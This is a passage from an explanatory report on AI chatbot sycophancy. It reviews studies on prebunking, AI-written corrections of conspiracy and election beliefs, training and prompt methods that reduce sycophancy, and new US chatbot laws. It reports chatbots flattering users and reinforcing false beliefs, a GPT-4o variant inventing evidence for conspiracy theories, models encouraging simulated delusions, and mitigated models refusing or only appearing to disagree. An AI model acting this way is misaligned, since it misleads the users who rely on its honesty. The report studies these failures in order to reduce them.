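The evidence is stronger when prebunking addresses specific claims. Linegar and colleagues tested this on 5,432 registered US voters shortly before the 2024 presidential election. About nine in ten talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and the rest read an article written by GPT-4o. Half the participants received content explaining what was wrong with rumors about either noncitizens voting or dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. The control group received AI-written material on other election topics, such as making a plan to vote.

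Everyone then read two short published articles that promoted the rumors and rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with them. Agreement was 0.32 points lower in the prebunking group than in the control group. About a week later, after the election, the difference was 0.20 points and still statistically significant. On a 100-point scale, these effects are 3.2 and 2.0 points, about the size of the reductions from Orchinik and Rand's warning and the sycophancy banner. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) reports an earlier experiment by the same group with 4,293 voters, in which AI-written prebunking also reduced belief in election rumors for at least a week.

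The chatbot did not clearly reduce belief in the rumors more than the article did. The article group had only 624 people, so either format could still have a small advantage, but an article is much cheaper to provide.

Prebunking also reduced belief in rumors about the topic it had not covered, by 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 a week later. This could be the broad protection that inoculation theory predicts, but because all the rumors were false, general suspicion could also have produced the improvement. Confidence in the national election rose by 0.16 points at first, which makes a general increase in cynicism less likely, though the gain was no longer detectable after the election.

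This success depended on knowing in advance which rumors people would encounter. What a chatbot tells the woman about her trip depends on what she types, so nobody can prepare a rebuttal beforehand. Prebunking against sycophancy has to teach people about the behavior itself, and the evidence that this works is weaker.

### Teaching people about AI's habits

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with an AI that sometimes steered them, using methods such as sycophancy, favoring particular brands and implying that it had human feelings. Two groups learned about such methods beforehand, but neither followed the AI's slanted recommendations significantly less often than the control group, which followed 71.7% of them. The only approach that significantly helped was an alert that appeared while the AI was steering people and did not require a written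 response.

With about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a useful benefit from prebunking. It did show that sycophancy is hard to spot, since people flagged only 4% of the sycophantic turns. They also followed the AI's recommendations more often after sycophancy (77%) than after any other method.

General lessons about AI have not done much better. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025), whose title gives the result: *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Relying on wrong answers is different from being swayed by sycophancy, since an AI can be wrong without agreeing with the user. But a lesson that doesn't reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations is unlikely to help people resist incorrect agreement, which is more pleasant to accept.

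Komissarov argues that telling students that AI makes things up is the wrong way to protect them, because it is only a supportive defense. He thinks they need to be fooled in a setting where the consequences are small. His courses let students rely on AI, run into its failures and practice deciding whether to accept an answer, check it or ask an expert. He reports that students went from enthusiasm to frustration and then to more selective trust, but these are informal observations from his own teaching, without a comparison group.

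His approach may be harder to apply to sycophancy than to invented facts. A student who submits a made-up reference soon finds out that it doesn't exist. Someone who has been wrongly reassured by a chatbot about a friendship may never find out, so a course would have to help students discover the problem, for example by having them give a chatbot both sides of a quarrel and compare the replies.

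## Which corrections change a belief after the conversation?

A correction can lower belief in a false claim by 10 or more points out of 100 if it gives people evidence that answers their own reasons for believing it. Simply telling them that the claim is false lowers belief much less. In one set of experiments, corrective conversations also reversed beliefs that an AI had just created. But no published study seems to have corrected a belief that a sycophantic chatbot had strengthened. When that belief is about a quarrel between friends, there are also far fewer facts to use in a correction.

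### What a correction adds to a disclaimer

Suppose a man thinks NASA faked the moon landing because the flag seems to wave, and a chatbot agrees with him. A disclaimer is only a warning that chatbots make mistakes or agree too readily. A good correction includes the fact that the landing was real and addresses his reason for doubting it, with the explanation that a rod along the top edge held the flag out. This gives him another explanation for what he saw, which research on retractions suggests he needs.

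Writing such a correction for each believer used to be impractical. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write one for each of 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants first described the theory and the evidence they found convincing. An AI condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory by responding to their evidence.

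Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

### Evidence, conversation and tailoring

The chatbot might have succeeded because of its evidence, its patience or people's faith in machines. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In an experiment with 1,290 people, the full dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points, while a chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8. The second chatbot still said that the theory was false and was just as warm, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about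 13 in the other versions.

Some of that 3.8-point drop might have happened anyway. The experiment had no group that discussed an unrelated topic, but in a follow-up experiment belief fell by 1.4 points after such a conversation. After subtracting 1.4 points from both results, the version without evidence has about a quarter of the full dialogue's effect.

Halving the length of the replies, calling the conversation a debate, or telling people that the chatbot would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the effect. But the experiment could easily have missed differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, and even 6 points is more than half of the full effect. People who knew the chatbot's goal moved 1.8 points less than those who did not, with an interval from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more, so the result is compatible with Orchinik and Rand's finding that a warning can make an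 AI less persuasive.

The back-and-forth may not be necessary either. In the follow-up experiment, with 903 people, a single message from GPT-5.2 that addressed their reasons had about 79% of the dialogue's effect (interval 58% to 101%), so a company could perhaps deliver most of the benefit in one reply.

Other experiments compared dialogues with simpler messages. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 US adults who endorsed such a theory. Some debated it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some discussed working from home, and the rest only read a statement that called their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no counterarguments.

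In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested Google's Gemini on theories that were only days old. They recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and 1,042 with such views about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some people read a list of 15 facts about the event, with citations, instead of having a dialogue.

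The table shows how much each approach lowered belief compared with an unrelated conversation, in points out of 100. The figures for the label and the fact lists are approximate, because they come from subtracting one reported difference from another.

| Beliefs | Dialogue | Simpler message | Effect of the simpler message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories people chose themselves | 13.1 | One message answering their reasons | 10.3 |
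| Antisemitic conspiracy theories | 13.1 | A label without evidence | 3.8 |
| Attempt to assassinate Trump | 7.0 | A list of facts | 1.4 |
| Killing of Kirk | 7.5 | A list of facts | 1.0 |

The label is the closest of these to a disclaimer, although it names the belief. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed fraud had affected the 2020 election. They also found that a dialogue addressing each person's own claim reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. Adapting the arguments to people's values as well made no significant difference.

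The fact lists probably did so little because they did not address each reader's reasons, which vary too much for any fixed list to cover. Rabb and colleagues examined what people had written in support of the "Great Replacement" theory and found that 60% of the claims were each made by only one person.

But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of tailoring. The fact lists reported what was known about an event, while the dialogues argued against a conspiracy. The single message also came from a different model and was about older theories, for which more evidence exists. A fairer test would compare a message that answers the reader's own reasons with an equally forceful one that answers someone else's.

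A correcting AI can also be wrong. In 34 conversations, Gemini told people that Kirk had not been murdered.

### How long corrections last

In the antisemitism experiment, the dialogue's effect on belief partly faded. Rabb and colleagues contacted participants again five to six weeks later, and among the 896 of 1,224 who responded, about 49% of the immediate change in belief remained. Average belief in the dialogue group had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 and then risen only to 70.3. Much of the apparent fading occurred because belief in the comparison group had also declined in the meantime.

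The evidence that a correction protects people against later false claims is weaker. People who had debated Gemini about the first attempt on Trump's life were less likely, two months later, to say that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about a second attempt. But a month after the Kirk dialogues, Costello and colleagues found no significant effect on conspiratorial beliefs about a church shooting. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

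Learning that one claim is false doesn't necessarily teach people to judge the next one. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

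The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. At the start of the last session, before they used it that day, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the study, with an interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 higher. They evidently had not become much better at spotting fakes. Yet over the four weeks, 18 of the 67 had become more confident that the AI was teaching them to spot fakes.

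Rani and colleagues found that when people judged new items just after using the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Participants may have come to depend on the chatbot, but they may also have been tired or bored. The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so it is better evidence that people failed to learn than that the chatbot made them worse.

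The 21-point benefit somewhat overstates how well the chatbot does, because the researchers had removed in advance the 6 of 55 items it got wrong. After a chatbot corrects someone about one quarrel, that person may be just as easy to flatter about the next.

### Correcting a belief that an AI created

In all the experiments described so far, people already held their false beliefs before the conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied a situation much closer to undoing an AI's influence. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it.

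In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o that lacked most of its safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Belief in the theory started at about 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. People also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative.

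Everyone the chatbot had tried to convince then received a two-step correction. First, they read that the AI might have used false or invented information and confirmed that they understood. Then they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and the first chatbot's instructions, and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

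A second experiment, with 814 people, used the standard GPT-4o. Belief rose by 11.9 points, then fell by 15.4 after the correction, again ending below its starting point. One participant's belief in a claim about the government spraying chemicals from planes rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10.

This correction worked much better than any disclaimer has, but it may not have undone the influence completely. People whose chatbot had argued against the theory from the start ended 12.1 points below their starting level in the first experiment and 12.9 below it in the second. People whose chatbot had misled and then corrected them ended only 5.8 and 3.2 points below.

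So between 6 and 10 points of the false argument's influence may have persisted, as we would expect from the continued influence effect. The gap could also be there because the corrective chatbot focused on specific false claims, while the other chatbot argued against the whole theory.

Costello and colleagues did not test the written notice and the conversation separately. The conversation probably produced most of the change in belief, given that a bare statement achieved little in the antisemitism experiment and debriefing failed completely after biased autocomplete. But this notice was more pointed than an ordinary disclaimer, because it told people that they had probably just read false claims. The researchers also measured belief immediately after the correction, so the results don't show whether the change lasted.

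The participants' beliefs were probably easier to correct than many that sycophancy reinforces. The beliefs had grown stronger just minutes earlier, in a conversation where people typed only about 120 words. Someone who has spent weeks explaining her side to a chatbot has had more time to find her own reasons for it. The participants had also started out unsure, whereas sycophancy often reinforces the beliefs of people who are already confident.

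When an AI has misled people by selecting true claims, there are also fewer false claims to correct. In the quarter of conversations where the chatbot's claims were most accurate, promoting a theory still raised belief in it by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. To correct such a belief, someone has to supply the facts the chatbot left out.

### Who should give the correction

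A correction can change people's beliefs even if they don't think it comes from a machine. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a doubtful belief with GPT-4o, introduced as either an AI or an "expert." The label made no significant difference. Only 45% of the expert group later wrote something showing they thought they had talked to a person, but the result was similar when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

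*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for theories about COVID-19. People's confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. They also saw the supposed person as more neutral than the AI, which statistically accounted for much of the difference.

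That comparison may exaggerate the advantage of a human source. The researchers excluded 87 people, roughly a third of the human-label group, for doubting that their partner was human. Doubters may be harder to persuade in general, and the researchers did not remove similar people from the AI group. Ballot and colleagues found that the excluded people had similar initial beliefs, ages and education to those who stayed, which reduces but does not eliminate this concern. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that people may have become warier of AI since the earlier study, especially on health.

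Trust in AI also affects how well an AI can correct people. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments for *Just the Facts*, the dialogue worked better for people who trusted AI more, but it still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. A disclaimer that lowers trust might therefore protect people from a misleading chatbot but also weaken a chatbot's corrections.

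This happened with the messages about party bias, which made an accurate chatbot less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the longer message also slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots in general (d = −0.10). But people do not necessarily reject a second AI after a first has misled them. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants accepted corrections from GPT-4o moments after reading that an AI had probably given them false information.

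None of these studies compared corrections from a fresh chatbot with corrections from the one that had misled the user, but the fresh one seems the better choice. If the original chatbot tends to give in, the user can get it to retract its agreement just by sounding doubtful, and the retraction is no better evidence than the agreement was. Switching to another company's model may help too. GPT-4o corrected people whom Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4 had persuaded.

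But the corrective chatbot in those experiments had instructions to find errors and a full record of what the first chatbot had been told to do, neither of which an ordinary user has. If the woman who left her friend out of the trip tells a second chatbot her story in the same way, it may well agree with her too, and she could mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

Allan Brooks also consulted a second chatbot about his supposed mathematical discovery. His case is weak evidence about how to correct beliefs about a quarrel, because a second chatbot can check mathematics without relying on the user's account, and Brooks already had doubts about the first one.

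The correction could also come from a tool that isn't a chatbot. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which users trusted more conversational chatbots more, even when the chatbots were badly wrong. The researchers found that a separate verification tool could make users more skeptical.

### Quarrels and plans

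Most of the beliefs in these experiments were about matters of fact, and the results varied even among those beliefs. Boissin and colleagues found that the dialogue lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 10 points, but belief in other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscience, by only 5 points.

Corrections are still untested on beliefs that sycophancy has strengthened. Cheng and colleagues measured how people judged their own quarrels after talking to an agreeing chatbot, but did not test whether a correction could reverse those judgments. Ibrahim and colleagues debriefed their participants too late to measure the debriefing's effect.

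A chatbot could correct the woman by saying that she may have treated her friend unfairly. It could respond to her point that he complained throughout their last trip, and suggest that he is angry because she had promised to include him. But if it has heard only her side, it can't know whether she made that promise.

A chatbot that lacks the facts could still ask questions. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* reports that conspiracy believers became less convinced after a chatbot prompted them to reflect on the uncertainties in their beliefs. Gemini did something similar when discussing the attempt on Trump's life, about which little was known. It relied less on evidence than chatbots had with older theories, and more on open questions and calls for caution.

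Costello and colleagues did not vary these strategies, so the strategies may not explain why belief fell. Questions that make the woman less sure could also mislead her if she was right.

Plans fall somewhere between conspiracy theories and quarrels. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who had been "deeply convinced that my project would be successful" and blamed the chatbot's sycophancy. A correction could draw on a check of the costs in such a plan, or of whether a competitor already sells the same thing. It couldn't establish that the project would fail, but it might give the user good reasons to be less certain.

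People also have to be willing to listen. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during the dialogue that challenged their beliefs, compared with three in the unrelated conversation, which had a group about half the size, and none while reading the fact list. The study presented people with corrections, but a user who is pleased with a chatbot's support has little reason to look for one.

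## Can models be made less sycophantic, and at what cost?

A correction only helps people who are willing to hear it after a conversation they enjoyed. A less sycophantic model would make many corrections unnecessary, and developers already have several ways to build one. In tests from September 2026, better instructions alone cut sycophancy by about half or more in four recent models. But cruder methods can make a model evasive or cold, or keep it from changing its answer when the user is right. Nearly all of this evidence comes from grading models' answers, so it doesn't show how much these methods reduce models' influence on people.

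### Changing the training

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update, which only restored the previous model. Developers can also train against sycophancy directly by giving less reward to answers that a grader marks as sycophantic. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites a document that describes both the withdrawal and a reward signal of this kind.

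The grader has to distinguish deserved agreement from undeserved. In Shapira and colleagues' idealized model, one extra unit of reward raised agreement with a false claim from 50% to 73%, and subtracting two units from every agreeing answer would lower it to 27%. But if the same penalty applied to agreement with true claims, a chatbot that had agreed with 90% of users who were right would agree with only 77% of them.

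Training a model to be friendlier can make it more sycophantic. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that five models trained to sound warmer and more empathetic were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce users' incorrect beliefs, especially when users expressed sadness. The warm models also made more mistakes in general. For example, most models will answer that coughing does not stop a heart attack, but a warm one might reply that it can sometimes bring relief.

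*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier preprint, includes the instructions for rewriting the training answers, which were to add empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings while preserving every factual detail. The models therefore apparently learned to be less accurate from the warm style itself. Ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem, since the warm models did almost as well as the originals on two standard benchmarks and refused harmful requests about as often. Models trained to be colder stayed as accurate or improved, so additional training alone doesn't explain the errors.

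Warmth seems to do harm mainly by changing what the model endorses. When Cheng and colleagues varied only the tone of a reply, not its verdict, warmth made no significant difference to how people judged a quarrel.

In inoculation prompting, another training method, developers train a model on examples of an unwanted behavior while explicitly instructing it to behave that way. They hope the model will associate the behavior with the instruction and stop when the instruction is absent. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reported some success with a small Google model, Gemma 2B. In training, users proposed correct answers to problems about common divisors, so the model could learn just to agree. Most instructions stating that the user was right made the model less likely to confirm wrong answers later.

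*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, examined what models did instead of agreeing. If a user says that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 3, a useful model should correct this to 6. When the researchers placed the training instruction after the user's message, agreement fell by 20.9 percentage points on average, and by up to 55.3 points for individual instructions. This would look like a large improvement on a test that counted only agreement, but the model actually corrected the user in less than 0.6% of responses in every condition. It often refused the task, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's wrong answer.

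### Letting AI agents find the method

Agents have had more success searching for training methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that they gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment problems to reduce, one at a time. For sycophancy, the agents worked on Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model that tended to give in to users' stated beliefs.

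Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and used the score to choose its next attempt. The agents could not use answers from a stronger model as training data. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, math and following instructions.

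For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held for models up to 4.7 times as large, and in most audits where another AI probed the model over one, three or five turns. Optimizing for a single benchmark, however, did not produce gains that generalized. This matters for sycophancy because a model that resists false claims may still approve of bad conduct.

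Chen and colleagues note that each winning score was the best of roughly 150 noisy results, so it is probably somewhat too high. Their three general capability tests also don't check whether a model still changes its answer when a user supplies good evidence, so a model that had merely become stubborn could pass them all.

### Changing the instructions

Developers can also change a model's behavior without retraining it by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message. *FIGS* (2026) compared an ordinary system prompt with a strictly factual one and a balanced one meant to reduce sycophancy without withholding deserved support. The table shows how often each model's answers were sycophantic.

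| Model | Ordinary prompt | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

The factual prompt reduced sycophancy by 5 to 18 points more than the balanced prompt did, but models then failed to give appropriate validation in 8.2% to 41.8% of cases, compared with at most 2 of 110 answers per model under the balanced prompt. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst trade-off, as its sycophancy fell by another 17.5 points while its validation failures rose by 40.9 points.

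A developer can make a model less flattering without making it cold, at least on this test. The researchers wrote the balanced prompt by hand to score well on their own rubric, so it would probably do less well on a different one.

Instructions may also wear off during a conversation. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) describes small tests with simulated users who made delusional claims. Telling the model to "be honest" at the fourth turn made it push back, but it affirmed the claims again within a few turns of the user returning to them. It could criticize the same claims correctly when shown them outside the conversation, so it did not lack the knowledge to do so.

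Luthra suspects that the model's own earlier replies influence it more than a brief instruction does, but has not tested this. If Luthra is right, a reminder to be honest may not be enough once the model has told the woman she was right to leave her friend out of the trip, and she may need to start a new conversation.

### Turning statements into questions

A user who writes "I did nothing wrong" instead of asking "Did I do anything wrong?" gives the model an opinion to agree with. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this difference in wording affects sycophancy and whether rewriting the user's message can reduce it.

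The researchers started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They turned each question into ten statements, some for the claim and some against it. These included plain statements, beliefs ("I believe that...") and convictions ("I am convinced that..."), with the beliefs and convictions in both the first and third person. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times. Two AI graders then scored the answers from 0 to 15 for signs of sycophancy such as flattery and excessive agreement.

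In a study summarized in the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, models' answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while their answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Convictions drew the most sycophancy, followed by beliefs and then plain statements. First-person wording also drew more sycophancy than third-person wording. According to the summary, models appear to infer how committed users are to a position and agree more with those who seem more committed.

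Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a question usually contains no opinion to agree with and so gives the model fewer chances to be sycophantic. But this can't explain why models were more sycophantic when a claim was stated as a conviction than when the same claim was stated plainly.

The researchers applied this finding by having a model rewrite statements as questions before answering. For example, "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" became "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" In a one-step version, the same model rewrote the message and answered it. In a two-step version, one model rewrote the message and passed only the question to another model to answer.

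The table converts the researchers' estimates into reductions in the odds that an answer scores above any given level of sycophancy, compared with no mitigation.

| Method | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| One-step rewriting | 62% |
| Two-step rewriting | 81% |

The two-step version probably works best because the answering model never receives the user's opinion. Changing only the perspective, from "I believe" to "the user believes," was much less effective. For first-person messages, it reduced the odds of sycophancy by about 21%, compared with 50% for telling the model not to be sycophantic.

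Rewriting a user's statement as a question can still hint at the user's opinion, as when a statement that Lionel Messi is not the greatest footballer of all time became "Is Lionel Messi not the greatest footballer of all time?" Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what a user means, especially in medical or mental health conversations, and that some users need reassurance. They tested only single replies to artificial prompts, none of which had a clear correct answer.

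The woman could use this method herself by asking whether it was fair to leave her friend out, instead of saying that it was. That would remove her verdict, but her account would still be one-sided.

### How far current models differ

Newer models are often less sycophantic, but sycophancy still varies widely between companies' models. In the experiments by Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4o was considerably more sycophantic than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among the newer models in *FIGS*, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave sycophantic answers more than twice as often as GPT-6 Astra under the ordinary prompt.

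Models also differ in how they respond to simulated delusional users. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) studied how a conversation's history changes chatbots' responses to delusional beliefs. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the simulated user's delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model tested tried to de-escalate. The study dates from April 2026, so it doesn't cover the latest versions.

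A single score for each model hides much of the variation. In medical conversations, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that sycophancy depended more on the question than on the model. Over several turns, a question one standard deviation more prone to sycophancy than average multiplied the odds of a sycophantic answer by about 16, compared with 5.6 for a model one standard deviation more sycophantic than average. The odds were also 2.62 times as high for users who claimed to be physicians as for laypeople. A company could therefore report a low average while its model gives in often on certain questions or to certain people.

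*Why LLMs Give In* also found that grounding reduced sycophancy. Grounding generally means giving a model reliable material to base its answer on, and little such material exists for a private quarrel.

### When a model stops listening to evidence

A model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on a test of whether it gives in to pressure, but it would also fail to correct a real mistake when a user pointed it out. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both behaviors in four small open models. When a model's first answer was correct, the researchers suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" When its first answer was wrong, they gave the model a reference note with supporting evidence.

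Before any extra training, the models abandoned correct answers under pressure 17% to 74% of the time, averaged over four sets of questions. When given the note, they corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers.

Ma and colleagues then trained each model on pairs of answers in which the preferred one held firm against pressure. For three of the models, this training reduced unjustified changes on all four sets of questions. But in 9 of those 12 cases, it also made the model less likely to correct itself on at least one of two measures, one where the evidence came as a reference note and one where it came as the user's own claim.

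The trade-off between resisting pressure and correcting mistakes is common but not inevitable, and its size varied widely. When Llama-3.1-8B checked factual claims, it gave in to pressure 32.9 points less often but also corrected itself 49 to 54 points less often. On questions about less well-known people and things, the same model gave in 41.9 points less often and corrected itself about 10 points more often. Some of the other losses in self-correction were only 1 to 3 points.

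Training on both skills at once helped, but in 7 of 16 cases it did not improve both. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviors, which may be why changing one without the other is hard. An attempt to separate them inside the models brought only modest gains, and not in every model.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a similar pattern in leading commercial models, so the problem isn't limited to small ones. It compared how often models adopted users' wrong suggestions with how often they adopted correct ones. The two rates rose and fell together across models and mitigation methods, with a correlation of 0.90 among open models. Measuring only how often models adopt wrong suggestions could therefore make a model that rarely adopts any suggestion look good at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

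Telling models not to be sycophantic can also make them hedge. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested models on questions where the user stated a false belief. In several settings, an instruction against sycophancy reduced the rate at which models abandoned correct answers for wrong ones by up to 6.5 points. But when DeepSeek and Doubao answered without step-by-step reasoning, the same instruction turned about a fifth of their correct answers into uncertain ones. This happened less often when the models reasoned first.

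Over-correction would be a particular problem in a quarrel, because the user supplies all the evidence. Suppose the woman remembers that her friend had said he would be away that weekend. A chatbot should now judge her more favorably, but an overly firm one might treat the new fact as more pressure to agree. Even before their training, the models that Ma and colleagues tested corrected themselves 7 to 15 points less often when the evidence came as the user's own claim than when it came as a reference note.

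A chatbot that objects by reflex is no more informative than one that agrees by reflex.

### Lower scores and smaller effects on people

None of these tests of training, instructions and rewriting measured what people believed afterward, including those that used real people's words. DelusionEval, from Stanford (2026), gives models 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. This is more realistic than using invented users, but the test still scores only the model's responses.

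Experiments in which people talked to more and less agreeable chatbots found smaller and less consistent differences than the gains in sycophancy scores might suggest. For example, people in personal conflicts did not blame the other person significantly more after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a neutral one.

A sycophancy score also measures only how often a chatbot wrongly agrees, not how much each agreement influences the user. Suppose a better prompt reduces how often a chatbot supports people who are in the wrong from 64% to 25%, similar to the improvement for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Out of 100 such people, 25 would still hear the same reassurance, and it might influence them just as much as before.

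Users would have better reason to believe a less sycophantic chatbot when it agrees with them. If both the old and improved chatbots agree with 95% of people who are right, someone who starts out 60% sure should become 69% sure after the old one agrees and 85% sure after the improved one does. A user who had learned to distrust the old chatbot would discount the new one too heavily, and keeping the same sycophancy warning could encourage that mistake.

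Many tests also mainly measure whether a model agrees with false claims. A model could score better on these tests and still mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention, as Chandra and colleagues showed in their simulation.

Naveed and Fain's experiment with an accuracy-first chatbot comes closest to testing, on people, a mitigation made to the model itself. People rated this chatbot lower than the ordinary version, and it did not detectably change how often they switched opinions, though the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference. Companies have a commercial reason to hesitate over such a change, because they would see the lower ratings immediately but would see any improvement in people's beliefs only if they measured it.

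## What can the interface do beyond showing a disclaimer?

An interface can flag a particular reply, show the user arguments against her view, or stop the chatbot from using what it remembers about her. Each feature addresses a weakness of general disclaimers, but there is little evidence on how well they work. In the most direct test, live alerts made people less likely to follow an AI's slanted suggestions, but the researchers did not measure beliefs. Companies have little commercial reason to add such features, so their adoption depends largely on the law, which until recently mainly required notices.

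### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to make several disclosures, but it does not mention sycophancy. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must always tell minors this if it knows they are minors, and in a continuing conversation it must repeat the message at least every three hours and remind them to take a break. It must also tell all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

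New York already had a companion chatbot law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, which also requires a reminder every three hours. California's law was the first to add protections specifically for young people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The notices in both laws are AI disclosures, which had no detectable effect on anything Ibrahim and colleagues measured in their banner experiment.

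*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs. The letter created no new legal duty, but attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection laws. Eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

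Two newer laws go beyond notices, mainly for children. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, repeals the special notices for minors, including the three-hour reminder. Operators that admit children will instead have to assess risks before releasing a chatbot and submit to independent audits (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). They must also turn off long-term memory and push notifications for children by default. Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027. The risk assessments cover serious harms such as physical injury and severe psychological harm, so one-sided advice about a friendship would probably not count.

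The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) forbids chatbots to "engage in flattery or sycophancy" with minors. Operators must apply this rule to every user until they have established that the user is an adult. The governor signed the law on October 28, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

The law doesn't define "flattery" or "sycophancy," although the attorney general may issue rules. A chatbot that tells a 15-year-old her essay is good might be flattering her or might be right. A company that fears a fine could make its chatbot withhold deserved praise, as some models in *FIGS* did when instructed to be strictly factual.

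Neither California's SB 243 nor New York's new law requires a sycophancy warning, though Ibrahim and colleagues cite both as examples of lawmakers considering warning labels. SB 243 requires an AI disclosure, and the New York law bans sycophancy itself.

### What labels can still do

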